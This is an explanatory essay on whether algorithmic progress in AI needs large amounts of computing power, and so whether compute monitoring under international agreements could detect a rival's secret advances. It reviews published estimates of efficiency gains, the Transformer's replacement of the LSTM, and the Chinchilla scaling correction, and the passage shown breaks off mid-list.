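# Does algorithmic progress in AI depend on computing power, and does that keep it visible to compute monitoring?

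## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve for two broad reasons. Developers use more computing power to train them, and researchers find methods that get more out of the same computing power. The gain from better methods is called algorithmic progress. The term usually covers better training data as well as better algorithms, and researchers measure it as the fall over time in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of capability.

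Computing power and methods look very different from outside. Large amounts of computing power require chips, buildings and electricity, which a foreign government has some chance of observing. A method can sit in one researcher's notebook. So a state or company might, in principle, find a decisive new method in secret and overtake its rivals without warning. Three claims, taken together, would imply that it could not:

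- The payoff claim: the biggest algorithmic gains appear only in very large training runs.
- The discovery claim: finding such gains takes heavy experimentation, which itself uses a great deal of computing power.
- The visibility claim: outsiders can observe that computing power, early enough to act on it and in a form that means something to them.

Critics answer that researchers developed many important methods using a handful of chips, and that gains from better data and the later stages of training need little computing power.

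### Training runs, compute and scaling laws

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During a training run, chips repeatedly adjust these numbers so that the model makes fewer errors. Each arithmetic step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total FLOP of a run is the usual measure of its size. "Compute" means both this arithmetic and the capacity to do it.

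Most of the work of training a model has traditionally happened in pretraining, a long first stage in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Post-training then shapes the pretrained model, for instance by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Some post-training takes very little compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

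A pretraining run takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) also uses this approximation. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If one chip sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 10,000 such chips finish the run in two weeks, while 100 need almost four years. A large run therefore normally needs a large cluster, meaning a group of chips with connections fast enough for them to work on one model together.

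Developers can forecast what a bigger run will bring because errors fall in a regular way as runs grow. A scaling law is a formula that fits this pattern. Ho and colleagues start from one of this form:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, a measure of the model's average error in predicting the next token, and *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The exponents α and β determine how fast the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. A small exponent means that each further cut in the loss requires many times more compute.

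### What a compute-equivalent gain measures

Suppose an old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new method needs 5 × 10²³. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 2, because the old one needs twice as much compute to match it. This gain may vary with the amount of compute, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write it as a function of compute, *f*(*C*). A developer who uses the new method with *C*/*f*(*C*) FLOP matches a developer who uses the old method with *C*. If *f* is constant, the gain is scale-independent and every developer gets it. If *f* rises with *C*, the gain is scale-dependent and developers with less compute get little of it.

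Suppose two methods perform equally well at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but above that point the removable part of the old method's loss falls in proportion to *C*^−0.10 and the new method's in proportion to *C*^−0.15. An old-method run of 10²¹ FLOP then matches a new-method run of 10²⁰, a gain of 10. An old-method run of 10²⁴ matches a new-method run of 10²², a gain of 100. A researcher who compared the two methods at 10¹⁸ FLOP would see no difference and might well drop the new one.

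A gain also needs a stated reference level, a difficulty that *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises. One can calculate how much more compute the methods of 2020 would need to match the results of 2024, or how much less the methods of 2024 would need to match the results of 2020. If gains depend on scale, the two answers differ, though both are correct. In the invented case, where each method is run with 10²² FLOP, the old method needs 100 times more compute to match the new method's result, while the new method needs only about 22 times less to match the old method's.

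### Where the three claims come from

Evidence for the payoff claim comes mainly from Gundlach and colleagues, who find that most of the efficiency gain they can reconstruct up to 2023 grew with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls the same pattern "moderate evidence" that attempts to limit algorithmic progress will fail unless they also limit compute. Of the works considered here, it comes closest to connecting the payoff claim to governance.

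Gundlach and colleagues also support the discovery claim, though more briefly. They argue that if a method's advantage shows only in large runs, a shortage of compute hinders finding it as well as using it, and they raise the possibility of algorithms that do worse than existing ones in small runs but better in large ones. Practitioners also report the opposite problem. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on trends in AI, Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. Small tests can therefore reject good methods and pass bad ones, which makes a large test valuable at some point. This does not show that the whole search has to be large, since a researcher with a good theory, or good luck, could go almost straight to the decisive test.

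The work relevant to the visibility claim is about verifying international agreements. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose researchers have proposed international limits on AI training, notes that most AI chips, weighted by performance, sit in relatively few large data centres, and that a small number of factories make nearly all the best ones. But Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, also concedes that a state would struggle to prove it had no secret AI research programme. He sees one possible sign of such a programme, which is unrelated to compute. Few people can push the frontier forward, so others might notice a government recruiting them. His colleagues Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track chips through the supply chain because covert data centres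 may be hard to detect, and they count algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification.

None of these sources makes the whole argument. Gundlach and colleagues discuss how limits on compute would affect progress but do not discuss monitoring. Barnett discusses monitoring and treats algorithmic progress mostly as a threat to it. The argument combines claims from several sources, and it needs all of those claims to be true.

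If the payoff claim fails, a rival can get the full benefit of a new method on a cluster too small to attract attention. It could have read about the method in a paper or stolen it, in which case any search needed to discover it would have happened in someone else's data centre. If the discovery claim fails, a rival can find the method quietly, and outsiders will see nothing until the big run starts. They would then underestimate the result, because the run would look like any other of its size. If the visibility claim fails, a rival may use enormous amounts of compute, and outsiders will either learn of it too late or see that the chips are busy without knowing what they are doing.

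Someone who gave each claim an 80 percent chance, and thought them independent, should give the conclusion only a 51 percent chance. The claims are not quite independent, because if a gain shows up in small runs, researchers can usually test it in small runs. Evidence against the payoff claim therefore tends to count against the discovery claim as well.

### Why a hidden method matters to intelligence services

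Intelligence services try to give governments strategic warning, meaning notice of a threatening development early enough to respond. For AI, the obvious thing to measure is computing power, or compute. A rival's compute is a fair guide to its position as long as everyone gets roughly the same capability from the same amount of compute.

A secret method breaks the link between chip count and capability. If a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute, a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 at the rival's scale brings it level, and a gain of 100 puts it well ahead, provided the leader does not have the method too. The number of chips does not change, so an analyst who counted them all correctly would still wrongly conclude that the rival was behind.

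Ordinary progress weakens compute monitoring in the same way, but more slowly. Barnett points out that rules prohibiting training runs above some size work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and anything a developer can train below the limit stays harmless. As methods improve, the compute needed for a dangerous model falls towards the limit and then below it. Governments can lower the limit in response, but then they have to find and watch smaller clusters. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model, Barnett thinks governance through compute would probably become infeasible. How long that takes depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and published estimates of that rate differ widely.

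### Estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress

The standard figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who collected test results for over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted the scaling law given above, adding the assumption that the effective size of the model, and of its training data, is multiplied by a constant factor each year. The fit implies that the pretraining compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every eight months, or fell roughly 3 times a year. From 2014 to 2023, this gives a total reduction of about 22,000 times, a number that others often quote for 2012 to 2023.

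Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive. They observe no gain as large as 10,000 times in their data, and they warn that recent methods may do little for small models. Their estimates of the halving time also have wide intervals. The preprint gave a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months, and the conference version gives a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises a more basic objection. The fitted formula treats all developers in a given year as having equally good algorithms, but some have better ones, and developers choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. If the developers with the best methods tend to use less data, the fit understates what data contributes and attributes the difference to the passage of time, so it overstates algorithmic progress. If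 they use the most data, the fit understates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45 percent a year was estimated as 93 percent under the first pattern and 16.5 percent under the second.

Whitfill has some evidence that the estimate is too high. Controlled experiments put the exponent on data, β, at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Because the estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, this suggests the rate is overstated by a factor of about nine. Dividing the exponential growth rate by nine would turn a fall of 3 times a year into one of about 1.13 times, and the cumulative fall of 22,000 times into one of about 3 times. Whitfill stresses that this is a first-pass argument and that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. The gap is a reason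 to distrust the estimate of 3 times a year, but a poor reason to replace it with 1.13.

Gundlach and colleagues avoid part of this problem by running experiments on individual methods and extrapolating the results to larger runs. They estimate algorithmic progress at about 2.1 times a year, or 3,360 times in total between 2012 and 2023.

Later estimates that include post-training are higher. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho accepts that Whitfill's criticism could be devastating for his own earlier paper, but still guesses that the compute needed for a given capability now falls about tenfold each year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He admits that this guess could easily change. He is also suspicious of it because it implies a million-fold gain in efficiency between OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and whose designs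 are not that different. He suspects that better data, and a few methods whose value grows with scale, explain much of the measured gain.

The fastest estimated rates of algorithmic progress are in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and uses an index that averages many benchmarks. For each score on the index, it finds the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to their training compute over time. The median line falls by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average of the lines gives a factor of about 60. Taking other evidence into account, the author expects a factor of about 20, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

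One critic objected that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 were driving the result. Many observers believe that both developers used a great deal of compute to make up for less efficient methods. A line that starts from such a model drops steeply as soon as a more efficient developer reaches the same score, even if nobody has invented anything in between. When the author reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the objection about those models. The general worry about inefficient starting models remains, because the slopes for single score levels range from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year. The steepest line starts with Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less compute.

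| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Time for a tenfold fall (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill's first-pass correction | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 1.13 times | 19 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining gains at the growing compute of notable models, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | 3 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 2 years |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | All training, current best guess | 10 times | 1 year |
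| MIRI | Catching up with known capabilities, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 7 to 10 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows that the goal is reachable, can often learn something about how the leader reached it, and can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. MIRI's figure concerns catching up, so it is relevant to how soon a dangerous capability might spread to small clusters, but much less relevant to whether one rival could leap ahead of everyone else.

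Thin data account for much of the rest. An estimate needs each model's training compute, capability and release date, and developers often don't disclose the compute. With little data, small choices can have large effects. In image recognition, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that the choice of benchmark and target score could change the estimated pace by a factor of about ten. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models on one capability scale, but three ways of estimating algorithmic progress from that scale still gave central estimates of 6×, 10× and 20× per year.

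Agreement between estimates can also mislead when they don't all measure the same quantity. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts three estimates of about 3 to 4 times a year side by side. One comes from pretraining compute, another from falling prices, and the third is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

This evidence supports little more than "several times a year, with great uncertainty." Even a precise average would leave the three claims open, because a government could not infer from it whether the gains reach small developers or only those at the frontier, or how large the gain from a single exceptional method could be. Individual methods are a better test, and the three claims become three questions to ask about each method.

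- Did the gain need scale to pay off? The evidence is a comparison of the method with its predecessor in small and large runs.
- Did it need much compute to find? The final run of a released model does not settle this. The relevant compute is what the researchers spent on trials, including the failed ones, and published papers often leave those out.
- Would an outside observer have noticed in time? The observer needs to have seen something before the method was in use, and what they saw has to have pointed to more than another busy data centre.

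## The Transformer's replacement of the LSTM

The LSTM was the standard design for language models in the years before 2017, and nearly all leading models since then have been Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues attribute more of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023 to this switch than to everything else they examined, so the payoff claim depends largely on this case.

### How the two designs read text

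An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries a memory from each token to the next. Learned gates control how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new token to add. Information from the start of a long passage must last through hundreds of these updates to affect how the network processes the end.

The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, has no running memory. Its central operation, self-attention, compares each token directly with every token before it and gives the relevant ones more weight. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so long texts take a lot of computation. But the Transformer also has a large practical advantage, which *LLM-e Guess* (Foley, Guo and colleagues, 2025) explains. During training, an LSTM has to process a passage in order, while a Transformer can process all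 of its tokens at once. AI chips perform huge numbers of operations in parallel, so a Transformer wastes less of their capacity. A compute-equivalent gain counts only FLOP, not waiting time, so it leaves this advantage out.

### How a small gap in exponents becomes a large gain

Suppose an LSTM trained with *C* FLOP comes within *a*·*C*^−*p* of the lowest possible loss, and a Transformer trained with *C* FLOP comes within *b*·*C*^−*q* of it. To match a Transformer run of size *C*, an LSTM needs a run of some other size, *C*ₗ, such that

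*a*·*C*ₗ^−*p* = *b*·*C*^−*q*

Solving for *C*ₗ and dividing by *C* gives the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = *C*ₗ/*C* = (*a*/*b*)^(1/*p*) · *C*^(*q*/*p* − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every size. If the Transformer's exponent is larger, the gain grows with *C*, at a rate that depends on the ratio of the exponents. The gain can therefore be very large even when both exponents are close to zero.

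Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern Transformer, with *a* = 39.7 and *b* = 86.2. The difference of 0.026 looks negligible. But the ratio is about 1.39, so the gain grows as *C*^0.39, and each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. Five such increases multiply it by almost 90. Putting the fitted constants into the formula gives these values:

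| Transformer run (FLOP) | LSTM run that would match it (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 37 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10²¹ | 220 |
| 10²² | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |

The calculation starts from the Transformer's compute because developers trained those Transformers, whereas nobody trained LSTMs large enough to match them. If it starts from the LSTM's compute, the gain grows as *C*^0.28 instead.

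### What the experiments measured

Gundlach and colleagues first tested improvements one at a time. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component with an older alternative, retuned the model, and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3. This is an easy target, which a modern Transformer reaches with roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP.

Most of the components made little difference. A newer activation function, the nonlinear step inside each layer, saved a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order saved a factor of 1.44. The choice of schedule for shrinking the parameter adjustments during training changed the result by less than 5 percent. The biggest gain after the Transformer itself, a factor of 1.87, came from normalising the numbers inside the network before each layer's main computation instead of after it. Replacing plain gradient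 descent with AdamW, a more elaborate rule for adjusting the parameters, gave a factor of 1.67.

Such gains combined to less than their product, although researchers often assume that they multiply. Multiplying the separate gains gives a saving of 21.7 times for moving from an LSTM to a modern Transformer at this small size, but the measured saving was 7.9 times. For four changes that came after the original Transformer, the product of the separate gains was 3.55 and the measured joint gain was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that older components suit one another, so that putting a single old part into a new model does more harm than the part did in its original setting. Whatever the reason, a developer who combines many published improvements should expect a much smaller gain than their product.

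These small-scale figures are not very precise. Gundlach and colleagues got 7.9 and 1.33 from curves fitted to many runs, but individual runs give 5.9 and 2.7.

They then trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs covering a similar range, on ordinary web text. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments made during training, separately for each design. All the final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, a graphics processor that Nvidia launched in 2017.

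To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer. To reach the harder target of 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the fitted curves to the amount of compute typical of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times.

A Transformer with the older components had almost the same exponent as the modern one, 0.089 compared with 0.093. The steeper slope therefore comes mostly from the basic design rather than later refinements.

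### Rebuilding the gain up to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate these curves to about 10²² FLOP, the size of notable models' training runs in 2023 according to the trend they use. They estimate a 352-fold gain at that scale from the move to Transformers and a 3.7-fold gain from Chinchilla scaling, a later correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data. Scale-independent improvements contribute a further factor of 2.6.

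The product of these three numbers is about 3,390, which matches the published total of 3,360, allowing for rounding. Because the factors multiply, the credit can fairly be divided in proportion to their logarithms. The logarithm of 352 × 3.7 is 88 percent of the logarithm of the total, so by this measure 88 percent of the gain depended on scale. The Transformer alone accounts for about 72 percent.

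Their total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000 times. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small improvements that nobody tested could explain the gap. There may also be no gap, if Whitfill is right that the larger estimate is too high.

The first version of the study, from 2025, reported gaps of 6.28 and 26 at the two loss levels and a total of 6,930 times by 2023. The revision raised both gaps and roughly halved the total, but the scale-dependent share fell only from 89 to 88 percent. The share therefore looks much more reliable than the total, and anyone quoting the total should say which version it comes from.

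Forethought uses the first version's figures to estimate how much of the gain would have remained if compute had stopped growing. The reconstructed efficiency gain over an LSTM between 2017 and 2025 was 21,400-fold. With runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have been 155-fold, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of that 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer. By this account, a developer who already had Transformers in 2017 and kept runs at that size would have gained very little from the next eight years of research.

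### The same models can show rapid progress or none

Scale dependence makes it hard to say how fast algorithms are improving. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. The models all use the same modern methods, and each is trained with more compute than the one before.

The efficiency of these mixture-of-experts models grows by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but not relative to a dense Transformer, which uses the whole network for every token. This is because the estimated advantage of the mixture-of-experts design over the dense Transformer is always a factor of about 2. The series includes no new inventions, so the growth relative to the LSTM comes entirely from larger runs, which widen the gap between two existing designs.

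An analyst who finds a yearly rate of algorithmic improvement therefore needs to know which older method was the baseline. A high rate measured against an old method can result entirely from growth in compute, in which case a rival with a fixed stock of chips would not get the same improvement.

### Gains that small models do get

A team at the University of Chicago ran a more direct test of what a developer can gain without scale. Foley and colleagues took a scaled-down version of OpenAI's GPT-2 as a baseline and added several techniques to it, first separately and then together. They expected three of the techniques to help at any size, and their results mostly agreed:

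- Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, gave a gain of about 2.3.
- Rotary position embedding, the newer way of encoding word order that Gundlach and colleagues also tested, gave about 1.5.
- FlashAttention, which reorganises how the chip moves data during self-attention, scored below 1 because it raised the count of FLOP. It also cut training time from 330 minutes to 250, which is the real point of it.

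The three together gave a gain of slightly over 3. Multi-query attention, which the team had classed as useful mainly in large models, did slightly worse than the baseline, at 0.91.

A revised version of the work reports tests on two models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The combined gain was 3.48 times on the smaller model and 1.80 times on the larger. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the drop is a reason for caution. Gains found in small models can shrink as well as grow with scale, so a technique's success on a small model does not show that its benefit is independent of scale.

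In these tests, the team also trained each model for a fixed 50,000 steps rather than until it stopped improving, so a technique that only speeds up early learning would look better than it is. They could not test a mixture-of-experts model at this size. Their estimate for the Transformer comes from the translation results in the original 2017 paper, where rival systems used 10 to 50 times as much compute for similar quality. That is the same order of magnitude as the 77 times that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate for 2017, although the task was different and at least one of the rivals was a convolutional network, not an LSTM.

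Foley and colleagues conclude that hardware restrictions can slow progress but cannot stop it, because some gains need no extra compute. They also find that the largest gains tend to depend on compute. By their figures, those gains are roughly 5 to 50 times each, compared with 2 to 4 times for techniques that work at any size.

### Can the curves be extended this far?

The reconstruction depends on extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the usual approximation, but the estimate for 2023 concerns runs of about 10²² FLOP. The fitted lines therefore have to stay straight for almost five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The LSTM line has to be extended even further, because the matching LSTM run would use about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

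Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive their estimate is to the gap between the exponents by making the gap 25 percent larger or smaller. When they held the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where they have data, and changed only the slopes, the total gain by 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, around a central estimate of 3,360. When they changed the exponents without holding the curves in place, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million times. The second range is less informative because that method also changes the predicted results at sizes where real measurements exist, but even the first range is very wide.

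The statistical errors are far smaller than this, at most 0.001 for the fitted exponents, but they measure only how well a straight line fits the experiments. The line could bend at larger sizes, and the exponents could differ on other data. Chinchilla's developers, for example, found an exponent of 0.154 for Transformers, using other data and another way of splitting text into tokens. Such a difference matters less if a change of dataset raises both exponents in the same proportion, because their ratio then stays the same and the gain grows just as fast.

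*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021) provides some independent evidence about the ratio. In its tests on speech, too, the LSTM did better at small sizes while the Transformer improved faster. The fitted exponents were 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the Transformer, which suggests a smaller effect than in the language experiments. With this ratio, a hundred-thousand-fold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's gain by about 8, compared with almost 90 for the ratio from the language experiments. Gundlach and colleagues also cite older comparisons that found little or no difference in exponents between designs, including one with mixed LSTM–Transformer models.

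The claim that the gain grows with scale is fairly well supported, but the figure of several hundredfold by 2023 is a rough guess. The payoff claim depends only on the first, because a gain that grows with scale already favours large runs. The size of the advantage still matters to an intelligence analyst, and it remains very uncertain.

### Was the LSTM given a fair chance?

Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers but very little time on large LSTMs. A badly tuned LSTM would make the Transformer look better than it is.

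The experiments show how much tuning can matter. The recommended recipe for LSTMs included dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training so that it does not memorise a small dataset. When Gundlach and colleagues switched dropout off, the loss of one LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. On their fitted curve, that improvement is equivalent to using about eight times as much compute, as large as the entire gap between the two designs at small sizes. They concede that much better training choices might exist and might even change the slope.

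The effect of any remaining tuning mistake on the payoff claim depends on whether the mistake gets worse with model size. If the LSTM is equally badly tuned at every size, correcting this would shift its whole curve without changing the exponent, so the Transformer's advantage would be smaller everywhere but would still grow with scale. If the tuning gets worse as the LSTM grows, the measured difference in slopes is partly an artefact. The second case is plausible because the LSTM settings came from a recipe for models of about 10 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues reduced the risk by retuning the learning rate across sizes and by checking a two-layer LSTM, which did worse throughout, but they did not retune everything else at each size.

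A later paper, *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), compares Transformers with the xLSTM, a modern redesign of the LSTM, and finds that the xLSTM reaches a lower training loss for the same compute. Its advantage grows with the length of text that the model handles at once. Gundlach and colleagues left out LSTM variants from after 2018 because they wanted to compare the Transformer with what developers had in 2017. Since the xLSTM is a new method, its results do not show that the old LSTM was badly tuned. But they suggest that the LSTM's weakness at scale may have come from fixable details of its design rather than from reading text in order. If so, a rival who never thought of the Transformer might have found another way to a large gain.

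### Did researchers find what they were looking for?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in an appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They call the finding about the past conclusive but question what it implies about the future.

Forecasters usually assume that an AI system's capability is the product of algorithmic efficiency, *A*, and training compute, *T*, so an improvement in *A* raises capability by the same proportion at any level of compute. Cunningham and colleagues offer an extreme alternative, in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) · *T* and better algorithms help only until *A* reaches *T*. With *T* at 10 units, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it again to 20 changes nothing. If *T* then also rises to 20, capability rises to 400. Under this model, a rival that had reached the limit set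 by its compute would gain nothing from a better algorithm until it obtained more chips.

But they point out that past research may have favoured large runs because compute was growing. A developer who expects to have ten times more compute in two years has reason to look for methods that will work well then. One with no prospect of more chips has no reason to look for such methods and could not test them, so it would look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that people invent what the conditions around them reward. A country under export controls might therefore produce a different mix of discoveries from the historical one.

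This objection is hard to dismiss because AI has had no long period in which a large, well-funded group had to work with fixed compute. Still, there is a little evidence against it. Before the Transformer, researchers had good reason to want gains on the small models of the time, and they tried many variants of the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues cite a survey that found none of these variants improved on the standard design.

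Cunningham and colleagues, however, estimate in a footnote that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs cannot explain this. If the estimate is right, progress at a fixed and fairly modest level of performance has been much faster than the small gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured for later refinements. The footnote gives no breakdown, and training time can fall for reasons that do not reduce the number of FLOP, such as software that keeps chips busier. Even so, the gap is large enough that a developer limited to small runs may have gained more since 2019 than the ablation tests suggest.

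### What the Transformer offers a rival with few chips

The Transformer only partly fits the payoff claim. Its advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, but it is already large in small runs, with a 29-fold gap on just eight V100 chips.

Suppose one developer had kept the Transformer secret while everyone else went on enlarging their LSTMs. On the fitted curves, an LSTM run of 10²² FLOP does no better than a Transformer run of about 3 × 10¹⁹. A single chip that sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second could finish the Transformer run in about 16 hours, but would need almost eight months for the LSTM run. The developer would gain even more by training a large Transformer, which is the part of the payoff claim that the evidence supports, but it could match its rivals without doing so.

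These figures are at least as uncertain as the curves they come from, and the true ratio could be several times smaller. A 50-fold gap would still let a developer with 2 percent of the leader's compute catch up.

Scale might limit how long such a secret could last, however. Forethought argues that a scale-dependent method becomes easier to notice as everyone's runs grow. In its example, a good implementation of the Transformer would now beat an LSTM by 1,000 times, and even a very poor one would beat it by 100 times, so a researcher with a large cluster would need little skill or luck to see the advantage. If this is right, other developers would probably stumble on the method as they scaled up. The argument is plausible, but the Transformer's history does not test it, because Google published the method as soon as it had the results.

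Josephson, a member of the Chicago team, draws a stronger conclusion in Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, writing that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. The training runs in the 2017 paper, at least, do not fit that description. The larger Transformer used about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while the group of convolutional models whose quality it roughly equalled had used 1.2 × 10²¹, about 50 times more. Someone monitoring for unusually large training runs in 2017 would have been watching the laboratory that trained the convolutional models rather than the one that developed the Transformer.

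## Chinchilla scaling and mixture-of-experts models

A researcher with eight chips could have seen that the Transformer was better than the LSTM. Two later improvements were harder to judge from small experiments: Chinchilla scaling, named after a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, and the mixture-of-experts design. In both cases, the first experiments that researchers published gave misleading results.

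### Kaplan's advice and the Chinchilla correction

Pretraining a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, so a developer with a fixed compute budget who doubles the model's size must halve the amount of text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), written mostly at OpenAI, gave developers an influential rule for choosing between the two. The team trained Transformers, mostly with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and found that with compute *C*, the best model size grew as *C*^0.73 and the best amount of text only as *C*^0.27. Under this rule, a developer with ten times as much compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text.

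Developers broadly followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, yet all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

To check the rule, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of tests, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and spent each on models of many sizes. For each budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because a model that is too small cannot make good use of the text and one that is too large sees too little of it. This best size grew with compute as *C*^0.49. Two other methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication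 attempt, disputes the published error margins, but its corrected fit raises the 0.46 exponent to 0.51, closer to the other two.

An exponent of about one half means that model size and training data should grow in proportion. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio only minimises training loss for a given training budget. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model for longer, because it is cheaper to run.

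Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same compute as Gopher. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0 percent. The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also used a better method for updating its parameters. But in a separate test at 10²¹ FLOP, with otherwise matching settings, a model sized by the new scaling rule also outperformed one sized by the old rule.

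The Chinchilla run took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, some 200 times the largest of the nine budgets. If all 400 test runs had used that largest budget, they would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, which is four weeks on 1,000 chips that each sustain 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Most runs were much smaller, though a few of the longest may have been larger. The search therefore used a lot of compute by academic standards, but probably no more than a modest multiple of what the Chinchilla run used to confirm its result, and perhaps much less.

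### How small models produced the wrong rule

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace much of the error to Kaplan and colleagues leaving the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into the numbers that the network works with, out of their counts. These are a negligible part of a large model but about half of one with 20 million parameters. Pearce and Song trained five models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters and found that the best model size grew as *C*^0.49 when they counted all the parameters, but as *C*^0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

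Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed its causes one at a time. They started with an exponent of 0.84, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured before adjusting it to 0.73. Three corrections made most of the difference:

- Kaplan and colleagues had left out the arithmetic in the model's last layer. The omission understated compute by about 10 percent in larger models and about 90 percent in the smallest. Including the last layer lowered the exponent to 0.71.
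- Developers usually raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens, and many small models reached their best stopping point before it ended. A shorter warm-up for smaller models lowered the exponent to 0.60.
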